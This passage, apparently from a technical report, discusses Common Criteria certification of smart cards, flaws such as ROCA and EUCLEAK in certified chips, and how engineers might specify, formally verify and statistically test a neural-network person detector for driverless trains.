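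Anyone who compared only the levels would underrate this product. The same is true of another Java Card virtual machine, which was certified at EAL4 with the highest design requirements added (ANSSI, 2012). Full evaluations at the top levels were rare at the time. Beckert and colleagues found over a thousand certified products in 2010, of which only three, all hardware, had reached EAL6 or higher.

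### Thales's proof of the C source

Thales chose to prove the C source directly. Its engineers write conditions beside the code in a formal language, and a tool called Frama-C generates the proof obligations. An earlier version of the product received an EAL6 certificate in 2021. Djoudi, Hána and Kosmatov (2022), in *Vérification formelle d'une carte à puce pour une certification Critères Communs*, report that the tool proved almost 99 per cent of the obligations automatically.

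The properties resemble the memory invariant above. For example, only the owner of an object may read its data. The engineers state each of about 50 such properties once, and the tool inserts a check at every point in the program where a violation could occur. *Proof of Security Properties* (Djoudi and Kosmatov, 2024) reports that, for a later version, the engineers still had to write about 1,000 scripts to guide the harder proofs, and the tools took five hours to run everything.

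| Project | Code | Formal model or annotations | Proofs | How the proof reaches the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Météor (1998) | 86,000 lines of Ada | 115,000 lines of B | 27,800 obligations | Refinement, then automatic translation |
| Gemalto (2007) | About 20,000 lines of C | Over 117,000 lines of Coq | Over 1,600 theorems | Manual review |
| Thales, EAL6 (2021) | Over 7,000 lines of C | Over 35,000 lines of annotations | Over 50,000 obligations | Direct proof of the C source |
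| Thales, figures for 2024 | 8,000 lines of C | 40,000 lines of annotations | 80,000 obligations | Direct proof of the C source |

Thales's tool generated about ten proof obligations for each line of code, compared with one for every three lines on Météor. This thirtyfold difference does not mean that the card was thirty times as hard to prove, because the tools divide proofs differently. Much of the difference comes from repeating each security check throughout the program. The figures show that engineers can now prove properties of existing C code, including the low-level memory operations that Météor's designers had excluded.

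Even so, the proof covers less than "EAL7 smart card" suggests. sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine*, an automatically compiled record of the February 2026 certificate, reproduces passages from the security target that exclude the loading and deletion of applets from the formal model. The engineers also had to alter some of the code to work around limits in the proof tool, so someone has to confirm that the altered code behaves like the original. Nor does a proof about C source cover errors introduced by the compiler. On Météor, the coded processor could detect such errors while the trains were running.

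Starting from the finished code also risks missing some of the necessary conditions. On SACEM, the conditions that engineers wrote this way were less complete than a later top-down specification. Thales faces less of this risk because its global properties come from the security policy, not the code. The detailed annotations could still reproduce a programmer's misunderstanding, but that would endanger security only if it made one of the global properties false, in which case the proof should fail.

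Djoudi and Kosmatov report that the evaluators welcomed the method because they no longer had to check how several models related to one another. In 2022, engineers from Thales (the developer), CEA-Leti (the laboratory) and ANSSI (the certification body) had together written a paper presenting the method, which Thales used and the other two judged. Frama-C comes from CEA-List, which belongs to the same public research organisation as CEA-Leti. CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products* describes how it worked with Thales to make the EAL7 proof possible. Few people understand proofs of this size, and a laboratory without that knowledge could hardly have judged them. But the overlap among these organisations resembles the small circle of railway experts that Villé described in 1998.

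There were attempts at EAL7 before the February 2026 certificate for version 5.1. Gemalto wrote an EAL7 security target for version 4.0.1 of its virtual machine, and Thales' *MultiApp V5.0 Java Card Virtual Machine* (2022) is another such target. ANSSI also certified version 5.0 at EAL7 in the same month as 5.1. Thales can reuse much of the proof from one version to the next, as RATP did with PERF, provided the code does not change too much.

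### Recognition abroad and the European scheme

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than two dozen countries accept one another's certificates so that each country doesn't have to repeat the evaluation. For products like this one, the arrangement covers certificates only up to EAL2, so the interpreter's EAL7 certificate counts as EAL2. A smaller European agreement, SOG-IS, recognises smart-card certificates up to EAL7. Agencies apparently need to cooperate much more closely before they trust another country's judgment on laser attacks and formal proofs.

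*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) has since created the European Union's own scheme, the EUCC. It grades certificates by attacker strength rather than EAL, with AVA_VAN grades 1 and 2 counting as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high". Companies cannot assess their own products. The laboratory and the certification body must each finish their work without objection, and the certificate or its report must indicate whether the certification covers the whole product or only parts of it.

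ANSSI issued the interpreter's certificate under the older French scheme, presumably because the evaluation had begun before the European scheme replaced it. Sec-certs lists another French smart-card certificate, valid from two days later, with an EUCC number.

The standard is also changing. The regulation, as amended up to January 2025, refers to the 2022 edition and allows certificates under version 3.1 until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), published in May, is a new edition of the part on assurance requirements. The regulation names the earlier edition by year, so the Commission would probably have to amend the regulation before laboratories could use the new edition for the EUCC.

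Two of the European rules would be awkward for an AI component. Grades 4 and 5 are normally available only for types of product with an agreed evaluation method, such as smart cards, so a new type would need its own method or an exception. A certificate holder also has to ensure that the products sold under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the certified one. Thales acknowledges that even a software patch to its card would require at least a formal update of the certificate. A supplier that retrained a neural network every month would have to go back to the certification body each time or keep selling the old version.

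## Flaws found in products that held Common Criteria certificates

Two of the best-documented flaws in certified products were in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. A third well-documented flaw was in payment terminals that many people wrongly thought had a Common Criteria certificate.

### Weak keys from certified chips

RSA, a common method for signing and encrypting data, starts from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and recovering the primes from it should be practically impossible. In January 2017, researchers discovered a flaw, later known as ROCA, in a software library on Infineon's chips. The library chose primes with a special structure to speed up key generation, and this structure let an attacker recover the primes from the public key alone. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, one of the research groups that found the flaw, estimates that this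 would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key and at most $80 for a 1,024-bit key.

The chips had certificates at EAL5 with additions, and the flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. The certificates for affected chips list the library by version number, so the flaw was inside the evaluated boundary. The keys worked normally, so functional tests could not reveal the problem. A proof that the library always returned two primes of the right length would also have succeeded. The library failed a different requirement, that outsiders must not be able to narrow down the choice of primes. CRoCS and its partners found the pattern by analysing a large number of keys exported from cards, without needing the source code that evaluators of such chips can normally read.

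The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55 per cent had an identity card with such a key. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017, and officials had seen no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). In a talk that month, under the heading "Certified is not Secure", Ansper (2017) asked how the flaw could have gone undetected.

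### Fourteen years of evaluations

The second flaw, EUCLEAK, affected another kind of digital signature on Infineon chips. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the duration of one step in the calculation depended on secret data. An attacker who measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions can use this to work out the private key and clone a device such as the YubiKey 5, which people use to log in to websites. The attacker needs about €10,000 of equipment and a few minutes with the device, and has to open its case.

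Most of the chips had passed vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN grade 5, the highest, and those built into computers at grade 4. The YubiKey's chip had an EAL6+ certificate that covered the faulty library, so this flaw was also inside the certified boundary. Roche estimates that it went unnoticed for 14 years. The counts by chip family show that it was missed in 77 evaluations and 27 maintenance procedures for smaller changes.

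If these 77 evaluations had been independent, each with a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been 0.95⁷⁷, or about 2 per cent. Either the chance of finding it was much lower than 5 per cent, or the evaluations were not independent. There is good reason to believe they were not independent. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the certificate database of that name, explains that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, and that confidentiality prevents others from repeating its work. The European rules also allow laboratories to reuse earlier results, which saves money but can carry an oversight from one certificate to the next.

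The flaw was hard to exploit. Roche worked on it for two years, with long breaks, and gave up once. Side-channel attacks were a standard part of smart-card evaluations, but Roche knew of no published attack on this algorithm, which some specialists considered safe. However, Roche saw early in the project that the duration varied, and found this surprising in such a sensitive operation. A cautious evaluator could have asked Infineon to remove the variation without first showing how to exploit it.

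### A terminal that was only "evaluated"

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two terminals that British shoppers used to enter their PINs, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The manufacturers had worked hard to make the terminals tamper-resistant but had not properly protected the connection to the customer's card. With cheap equipment, the researchers could record the card details and the PIN, which was enough to make a working magnetic-stripe copy of the card.

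Visa had approved both terminals under its own scheme, and the Ingenico model had also passed what the banks called a Common Criteria evaluation. When the researchers asked GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that acted as certification body, they learned that the terminal was "evaluated" but not "certified". The banks' trade association, APACS, had approved it on the basis of a secret report by an unnamed laboratory, whose work no national agency had checked. GCHQ objected to false claims of certification but not to the word "evaluated", and few shopkeepers could have known the difference. Specialists also overlook it. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in Common Criteria evaluations, lists a terminal defeated in this way as a certified product, although it was certified only under other schemes.

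| Case | What the laboratory examined | Level | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Infineon chips with their RSA library | EAL5+ | A pattern in the secret primes |
| EUCLEAK | Infineon chips with their signature library | AVA_VAN grade 4 or 5 | A duration that depended on secret data |
| Payment terminal | The Ingenico i3300 | None certified | An exposed connection to the card |

The terminal's flaw was also inside the boundary, because the protection profile required manufacturers to secure the connection. Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could meet this requirement, and think the profile should never have been based on the assumption that one could. If they are right, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every such terminal.

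### Why evaluations miss flaws

An evaluation's boundary or assumptions can exclude the most likely attack, although a narrow boundary does not explain any of these three flaws. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network interface, where most buyers would expect an attack. A version of Windows received EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

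Sometimes a flaw arises from the way one certified product uses another. One certified library offered secure and fast versions of its signature functions. According to its security target, the fast versions had no protection against side-channel attacks, but the maker of a certified smart card apparently used them by mistake. The library worked as documented. Similarly, a train's position software can meet its specification while the trackside computer is built on a different assumption about acceleration.

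The defence that an attack was unknown at the time is reasonable for EUCLEAK, though the general type of attack was familiar. It is weaker for ROCA, because a mathematical method for exploiting partly predictable primes had existed since 1996, and researchers had used it on Taiwanese identity cards in 2013. It fails for the payment terminals, because an earlier survey, written with help from Ingenico's engineers, had described the same types of weakness.

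Drimer and colleagues put much of the blame on laboratories competing for manufacturers' money, which they said lowers standards. Agencies could withdraw a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no agency that had done so. GCHQ replied that the certification body's involvement in each evaluation counters this pressure. In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) still blamed the certification process as well as the design.

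The terminal case cannot settle this dispute, because the safeguard GCHQ described was missing. Germany's national agency, the BSI, did review the Infineon chips, and it missed the flaws. That does not show that a laboratory was lenient to please its customer, because an honest evaluator using the usual methods might have missed both flaws, and an agency reviewing the evaluator's report would probably not notice them. Vendor payment is a plausible cause of poor evaluations, but these cases provide little direct evidence of it.

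Who bears the loss when a product fails also matters. RATP would have had to answer for a collision on line 14, whereas British banks could often leave customers or shops to bear the cost of fraud. According to Drimer and colleagues, the banks saved perhaps a dollar per card on 70 million accounts by choosing a cheaper type of card that left the PIN exposed on its way from the terminal. The researchers proposed that certification bodies pay outsiders for every flaw they find in products the public has to rely on, $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, so that a careless laboratory would cost the certification body money. The rewards would also attract people who do not share the laboratory's habits, which might have helped to find EUCLEAK sooner.

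Secrecy makes outside checks harder, yet it improves a product's attack rating, because an attack counts as more difficult if it requires confidential knowledge of the product. The researchers who found ROCA objected that this may delay the discovery of a flaw until millions of devices contain it.

### What the certificate statistics show

Janovsky and colleagues compared 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. They linked 88 of the active certificates (5.4 per cent) and 274 of the archived ones (7.4 per cent) to at least one known vulnerability. About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date. The most common types of vulnerability, such as writing beyond the memory reserved for a program, were similar to those in open-source software.

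Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. On a scale where −1 means a perfect inverse relation and 0 means none, EAL had a correlation of −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities, which could easily be chance, and −0.28 with their average severity. For the AVA_VAN grade, the figures were −0.08 and −0.34. Janovsky and colleagues call the relation with severity strong, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The assurance level may not be the cause of the lower severity, since products at different levels also differ in kind and in how many researchers examine them.

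These figures leave out smart cards, which undergo the most thorough certification, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. Janovsky and colleagues found only two smart card vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, 16 of them through ROCA. They consider their totals a lower bound because many flaws never reach the database. But about 11 per cent of the product matches they checked by hand were wrong, and their method also counts flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined. They did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so the statistics cannot show how many flaws certification prevents.

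### Certificates and patches

The EAL7 certificate for Thales's interpreter covers four exact configurations, each with its own revision number and "filter set". When a flaw becomes public, the customer may have to choose between the certified version with the flaw and a patched version without a certificate. A customer whose contract requires certification therefore has a reason to keep using the flawed version.

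Developers can make minor changes to a certified product through a maintenance procedure, without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products in which a vulnerability was found after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in place, with an instruction to users to keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. In several cases, a flaw was declared to be outside the evaluated boundary, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

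Certificates rarely seem to be withdrawn because of a known flaw. The study found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests that they were withdrawn early, but only two of the products they covered had a listed vulnerability. The public records do not give the reasons for withdrawal.

Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working patch, but most chips already in use cannot receive it. Yubico had switched to its own library in May, which protected new YubiKeys but not those it had already sold. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by BSI apparently had to go through certification again with updated software.

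### The case for the scheme

Roche recommends that people keep using the affected devices. Most attacks on online accounts are remote, for example through a fake login page, and a YubiKey still protects against those. EUCLEAK requires physical access, skill and a new set of measurements for each secret. This is a good defence of chips with EUCLEAK, but not of chips with ROCA, because a ROCA attacker needed only a public key and some rented computers.

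Certification also creates a record of a product's components, because the certificate for a card refers to those for its chip and library. Janovsky and colleagues followed these references automatically, linking 16 certificates directly to ROCA and finding another 119 that referred to those 16. A search of the official portal for the library's version number found 32 certificates. A reference does not prove that a product is vulnerable, but it gives the product's owner a reason to check.

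Even so, following references between products would not have led directly to Estonia's cards. In June 2017, an Austrian company's incident notice went to all EU member states and named two affected products. References from those products lead to a different chip from the one in Estonia's cards. The two chips had only the library in common, so someone had to know to look for it. The Estonian government learned of the problem in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with their cards.

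The European Commission's rules for the EUCC address some of these weaknesses. Applicants must describe how they handle and disclose vulnerabilities. The certification body can review a certificate, ask the laboratory to re-evaluate the product, and suspend the certificate until the holder has dealt with the problem. During a suspension, the holder must stop advertising the product as certified. If the product carries the scheme's label, the label's QR code must link to the certificate's current status. These rules should speed up the response to a known flaw but would not have helped anyone find EUCLEAK sooner.

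### The railway record and AI components

Line 14's software ran for more than two decades without a known fault and encountered a large sample of the situations it had to handle. Chips with the ROCA flaw also worked for years without visible trouble, but that didn't show they were secure, because the keys functioned normally and the flaw could be found only by studying them.

The railway's record also looks better because fewer people have examined the software. Researchers can buy a YubiKey and take it apart, but they cannot buy a line 14 controller. A fault in the controller that never appears in normal traffic could remain undiscovered. If the railway has no attackers, the fault might also remain harmless, whereas a hidden flaw in a chip becomes dangerous as soon as somebody learns how to exploit it, so a security certificate can lose its value even if the product hasn't changed.

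An AI component may resemble either case, depending on who can reach its inputs. For a camera and neural network in a closed métro tunnel, the hazards would mostly be dirt, poor light and unusual reflections. These do not adapt to the network's weaknesses, so years of operation with a frozen version would be useful evidence. On an open line, somebody could place an altered image beside the track, and a good record on ordinary days would be little evidence that the network could withstand that.

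The smart-card laboratories' approach is useful for such a component because it does not require a complete specification. Evaluators can search for images that make the network miss a stop signal and rate how much time, skill and equipment each attack takes. But EUCLEAK shows that a failed search may prove little, even after dozens of attempts by specialists. The problem is greater for an AI component that anyone can use over the internet, since attackers can try as many inputs as they like and share the ones that work.

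## Stating requirements for a learned component and gathering evidence

A driver on an open railway watches for signals and people on the track. To run such a line without drivers, an operator might buy a camera and a neural network that reports people and stop signals ahead. The first steps of the line 14 procedure would work for this component, but the procedure would fail soon after.

Engineers begin with the requirement in ordinary language, which is that the train must stop before it reaches a person on the track. A train travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can slow by 1 metre per second every second needs 200 metres to stop. If the computers take half a second to react, the train covers another 10 metres, so the network has to report a person at 210 metres. In the notation of B, this becomes

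person_within_210_m = TRUE ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

The left side describes the track, but the program receives only an image. Let *P* be the set of all images that show a person on the track within 210 metres. The specification of the network is then

image ∈ *P* ⇒ report = TRUE

To refine this into a program, engineers need a definition of *P* in terms of brightness values, and nobody has one. The B method would let them name the set *P* without defining it, but the program would then have to be correct whatever *P* contained. The only program that meets this condition reports a person in every image, so the train would never leave the station.

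Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues draw the same contrast with the métro in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, which they wrote for PRISSMA, a French research project on automated road vehicles that ended in 2024. They add that engineers could formally define a pedestrian only by making the definition so narrow that the system's performance would suffer.

### How much of a function engineers can specify

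Some learned components have a complete specification. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. The right answers already existed in the table, and engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce them in far less memory. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) cites ACAS Xu as a learned application whose requirements have a mathematical definition.

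Researchers have written ten rules for these networks. One is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An annual competition compares programs that try to prove such rules or find counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 combinations of rule and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the rule held for 139 combinations and found counterexamples for the other 47. When researchers first attempted these proofs, some took days and others never finished. An assessor of such a component could now demand a proof, much as on line 14, and would have good grounds to refuse a network with a counterexample.

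For other functions, engineers can specify only part of the behaviour. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. No formula gives the remaining life of a worn bearing, but engineers know that certain changes in the sensor readings must not move the estimate in the wrong direction. They can also require the estimate to stay within a given range when the sensor readings are within specified limits. Seven programs settled all 62 tasks of this kind, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. A network could satisfy all these rules and still give poor estimates, so tests are needed as well as proofs.

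Engineers have to rely almost entirely on examples to specify the detection of people. They can require an answer within half a second, or require the box marking a person to lie inside the image, but these rules don't determine whether a shape on the track is a person or a bush. It therefore makes sense to keep the learned part small. For instance, once the network has marked a person in the image, ordinary software can use the camera's height and angle to calculate how far away the person is, and engineers can specify that calculation and prove it correct.

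Terrier describes using a simulator to turn examples into a formal specification. The simulator's designers know where they have placed each person, so they can define *P* as all images that the simulator can draw with a person within 210 metres. One set of tasks in the 2026 competition works similarly. A network draws a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead, and a second network has to estimate that distance from the picture. The best programs settled 20 of the 21 tasks, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The pictures were at most 64 pixels wide, and the proofs cover only scenes that the first network can draw. The original problem remains in another form, because someone would still have to show that real scenes are similar enough to the drawn ones.

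### What engineers can write instead

Without a definition of *P*, engineers can still write requirements that an assessor can check. The figures in these examples are only illustrations.

| Requirement | Example for the train | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Up to 72 km/h, in daylight, with visibility of at least 300 metres and a clean lens | Compare it with the planned line and the recorded data |
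| Error rates by class | At 210 metres, at most 1 miss in 1,000 for adults, for children, for wheelchair users and for stop signals | Test each class on images the developers have not seen |
| Data | Every class appears in every permitted kind of light and weather, at the size it has at 210 metres | Review the sampling plan and relabel some of the images |
| Unfamiliar input | The component gives a warning within half a second when conditions leave the operating domain | Show it fog, snow and a dirty lens |

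The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the component may be used. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a network that inspects photographs of welds in a factory. Its domain allows a certain range of brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a displacement of up to 5 millimetres. A German specification from 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, describes how to draw up and maintain such a domain for railways. The limits should be set on quantities the train can measure. Visibility in metres is a suitable quantity because a sensor can measure it, but "light rain" is a poor limit if nothing on board can distinguish it from heavy rain.

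In PRISSMA's trial of an automated shuttle, the engineers excluded roundabouts from the domain because their test track had none. This was sensible, since they could not have tested the shuttle on one, but a city using the shuttle would need a route without roundabouts. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* recommends describing the domain from both the intended use and the available data. If a train line has a tunnel mouth where the light changes suddenly and the data include no images of such a place, the team must either collect some or restrict the train's operation.

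Each class needs its own error rate because an average can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose a test contains 100,000 people, of whom 200 use wheelchairs. A network that misses all 200 and nobody else still detects 99.8 per cent of the people. Even detecting all 200 would be weak evidence. By the usual statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*, which here is 1.5 per cent. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the team would need to test about 3,000 wheelchair users without a miss. Thirty consecutive pictures of one person count as little more than one case, because the network will probably make the same mistake in most of them.

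The data requirements depend partly on the camera's resolution and the distance at which the network must recognise a person. A camera that spreads 2,000 pixels over an angle of 30 degrees covers about 5.5 centimetres per pixel at a distance of 210 metres, so a person 1.7 metres tall is only 31 pixels high. Thousands of close-up photographs of pedestrians would be weak evidence that the network can recognise such a small figure.

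Delseny and colleagues compare several ways of choosing the images. Random sampling gives every situation the same chance of selection but may produce hardly any rare ones. In stratified sampling, the team divides the domain into groups, such as day and dusk, and draws a random sample from each. Experts who know the railway can also choose the cases, but confidence then depends on their judgment. Missing data can bias any of these methods. If the camera often fails in heavy rain, for example, the recordings will lack the conditions in which the network is most likely to have trouble.

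The last requirement in the table, a warning about unfamiliar input, is hard to meet because the component has to detect when it is operating outside the conditions it can handle. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider it feasible to detect when incoming data differ from the training data, using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, but they see responding to the warning as harder. If the response is to retrain the network, the operating domain may also have to change, and the validation has to be updated to match. The warning also has its own error rates. If the detector misses one foggy morning in ten, the train will rely on the network on those mornings even though the network was not tested in such fog.

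These requirements are useful, but none of them replaces a rule like *x* ≤ *L*, because a person still has to judge each new image.

### Proving that a small change leaves the label alone

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on the sum. In a common type of neuron, a negative sum becomes zero. After training, the weights no longer change and the network is an ordinary mathematical function, so people can prove things about it.

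Local robustness is the property that researchers study most. A network is robust at a sample image *x* if it gives the same label to *x* and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a small number *ε*. Régnier and colleagues describe a three-step proof technique known as bound propagation. A program first represents all the permitted images at once, by giving each pixel the range of values within *ε* of its value in *x*. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron can produce. Finally, it checks whether every possible output leads to the right label.

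An image with a single pixel of brightness *x* and a network with two neurons are enough to show how it works:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 100)

*h*₂ = max(0, 100 − *x*)

score = 15 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

A positive score means "person". The sample has brightness 100, so its score is 15. With *ε* = 10, the question is whether the score stays positive for every brightness from 90 to 110.

Over this range, *h*₁ and *h*₂ can each be anything from 0 to 10. The program treats the two ranges as independent, so it calculates that the score is at least 15 − 10 − 10 = −5, which is not enough for a proof. The score never actually falls that low, because *h*₁ is positive only above 100 and *h*₂ only below 100.

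It can recover the information by splitting the problem, a method called branch and bound. For brightness from 90 to 100, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 10, so the score is at least 5. For brightness from 100 to 110, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 10, so the score is again at least 5. The two halves cover every case, so the proof is complete. With *ε* = 20 the proof would fail because there is a genuine counterexample, a brightness of 120, which gives a score of −5.

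Another remedy is to replace the ranges with shapes called zonotopes, which record how values depend on one another. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance in several fixed directions. In the example, the sums inside the two neurons are *x* − 100 and 100 − *x*. Ordinary ranges would allow these to add up to anything between −20 and 20. A zonotope represents them as 10*e* and −10*e*, with the same *e* between −1 and 1, so the program can calculate that they always add up to zero.

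The computation needed for splitting can grow quickly with the number of neurons. Each neuron can be in one of two states, so *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Programs avoid most of these cases because many neurons stay in the same state for all permitted inputs, and because a good bound can settle a large group of cases at once.

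Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe an approach that needs less computation, in which designers build the network so that its output can change only at a limited rate. In the example, the score changes by at most 1 for each unit of brightness. A score of 15 therefore cannot reach zero unless the brightness changes by at least 15, and no splitting is necessary. The system can also do this calculation while the train is running. If the score is only 2, a change of two units might alter the label, and the system could treat the result as doubtful.

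### The sizes of network that tools can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The tool descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) show that VGG-16 was also among that year's tasks. The competition grew from 25 sets of tasks in 2025 to 30 in 2026.

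The best program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the 2026 competition, or 94 per cent. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. On classifiers with about 3 million parameters that sort small pictures into 100 classes, the same program settled 160 of 200 tasks. Ladner and colleagues explain that the easiest of these tasks were removed beforehand, so the figure understates the program's performance on ordinary images.

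Régnier and colleagues reported in 2024 that most tools could not handle object detectors or transformers, a type of network common in newer AI systems. By 2026, at least half of the participants had voted to include both in the main competition, but in reduced versions. The transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and the detector worked on images of 52 by 52 pixels. If the train's camera had that resolution, each pixel would cover about 2.1 metres at a distance of 210 metres, so a person would be smaller than one pixel. For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives proved bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, but these do not extend to the output of the whole model.

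The tools can also be wrong. The 2026 results list wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen programs. The winner had one, and the program in fourth place had 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and had none. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and rounding may decide the outcome close to the boundary between two labels.

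On line 14, engineers had to justify every rule they added to the prover, and a railway assessor would presumably want similar assurance about a tool that checks neural networks. Ladner and colleagues hope that such tools will eventually have to supply a proof with each positive answer. A much simpler program could then check the proof, and the assessor would need to trust only that program.

### Why robustness is not detection

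A network that reports "no person" for every image is perfectly robust, since no change to an image alters the label, and a tool could prove this instantly. But it would let the train run people over. Robustness is valuable only where the network labels the sample image correctly.

Even with correct labels, a proof covers only a small region around each sample. A typical *ε* in these tasks is 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If a person in a dark coat takes one step to the side, the pixels at the edge of the coat may change by 100 or more. The new image is then far outside the proved region, although the situation is the same for the railway's purposes.

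Researchers have tried to prove robustness against movement directly. In one set of 100 tasks in the 2026 competition, a camera moves or turns slightly while a network names an object in a room. The permitted movement is about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a train at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond. The best programs proved robustness in 93 tasks and found counterexamples in 6.

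Networks that are easy to prove robust tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for several networks trained for provable robustness. One of the best, which sorts small colour pictures into ten classes, labelled 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels would alter the correct label. For changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for a similar network were 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks label well over 95 per cent of these pictures correctly. For the train, a designer might have to accept a network that misses more people under normal conditions in exchange for protection against small disturbances.

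That protection may still be worth having, because camera noise and slight changes in brightness occur on every journey, and an attacker may look for tiny alterations that fool the network. A proof can show that such changes to particular images won't fool it. To draw conclusions about the images the train's camera will capture in service, the team has to treat the images covered by proofs as a sample and use the same statistics as for an ordinary test.

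### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the operator needs a failure-free period so long that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through it. This gives

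*T* = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

One train running day and night would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 trains running 20 hours a day collects 7.3 million hours a year and would need about 410 years. A weaker target would shorten these times proportionally. The ranges for the safety integrity levels in the table come from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Meaning | Failure-free hours | Time for 1,000 trains |
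|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Lower limit of SIL 4 | 3 billion | 410 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | Upper limit of SIL 4 | 300 million | 41 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | Upper limit of SIL 3 | 30 million | 4 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | Upper limit of SIL 2 | 3 million | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 300,000 | 15 days |

These figures assume that no dangerous failure occurs during the test. If one does, the operator needs 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion to support the strictest figure, which would take the fleet about 650 years. They also assume that someone notices every failure. If the network fails to detect a person on the track who then steps off in time, there is no accident and perhaps no record. If half the failures go unnoticed, the required time doubles.

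Measuring tests in encounters instead of hours can save a lot of time. Suppose a train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours. A rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour then allows the network to miss one person in a million, and about 3 million encounters without a miss would be enough to show this. Engineers can stage or simulate encounters without waiting through the hours between them, but the mix has to resemble real encounters. At the same encounter rate, the example requirement in the earlier table is modest, because a network that misses one person in 1,000 has a dangerous failure every million hours, which is good enough only for SIL 1.

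Evidence from before the test can also shorten it. Suppose engineers consider it equally likely that the failure rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁷ per hour. After about 29.5 million hours without a failure, which the fleet would take only four years to accumulate, they can be 95 per cent sure that the rate is the lower one. But this result depends on having ruled out every rate in between. A system with a rate of 10⁻⁸, a hundred times worse than the engineers would now believe, has a 74 per cent chance of running that long without a failure.

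For line 14, one could argue that the proofs made the software likely to be free of faults, so intermediate failure rates were implausible. No comparable argument applies to a network trained on examples. It probably has many rare errors of different kinds, so intermediate rates are to be expected.

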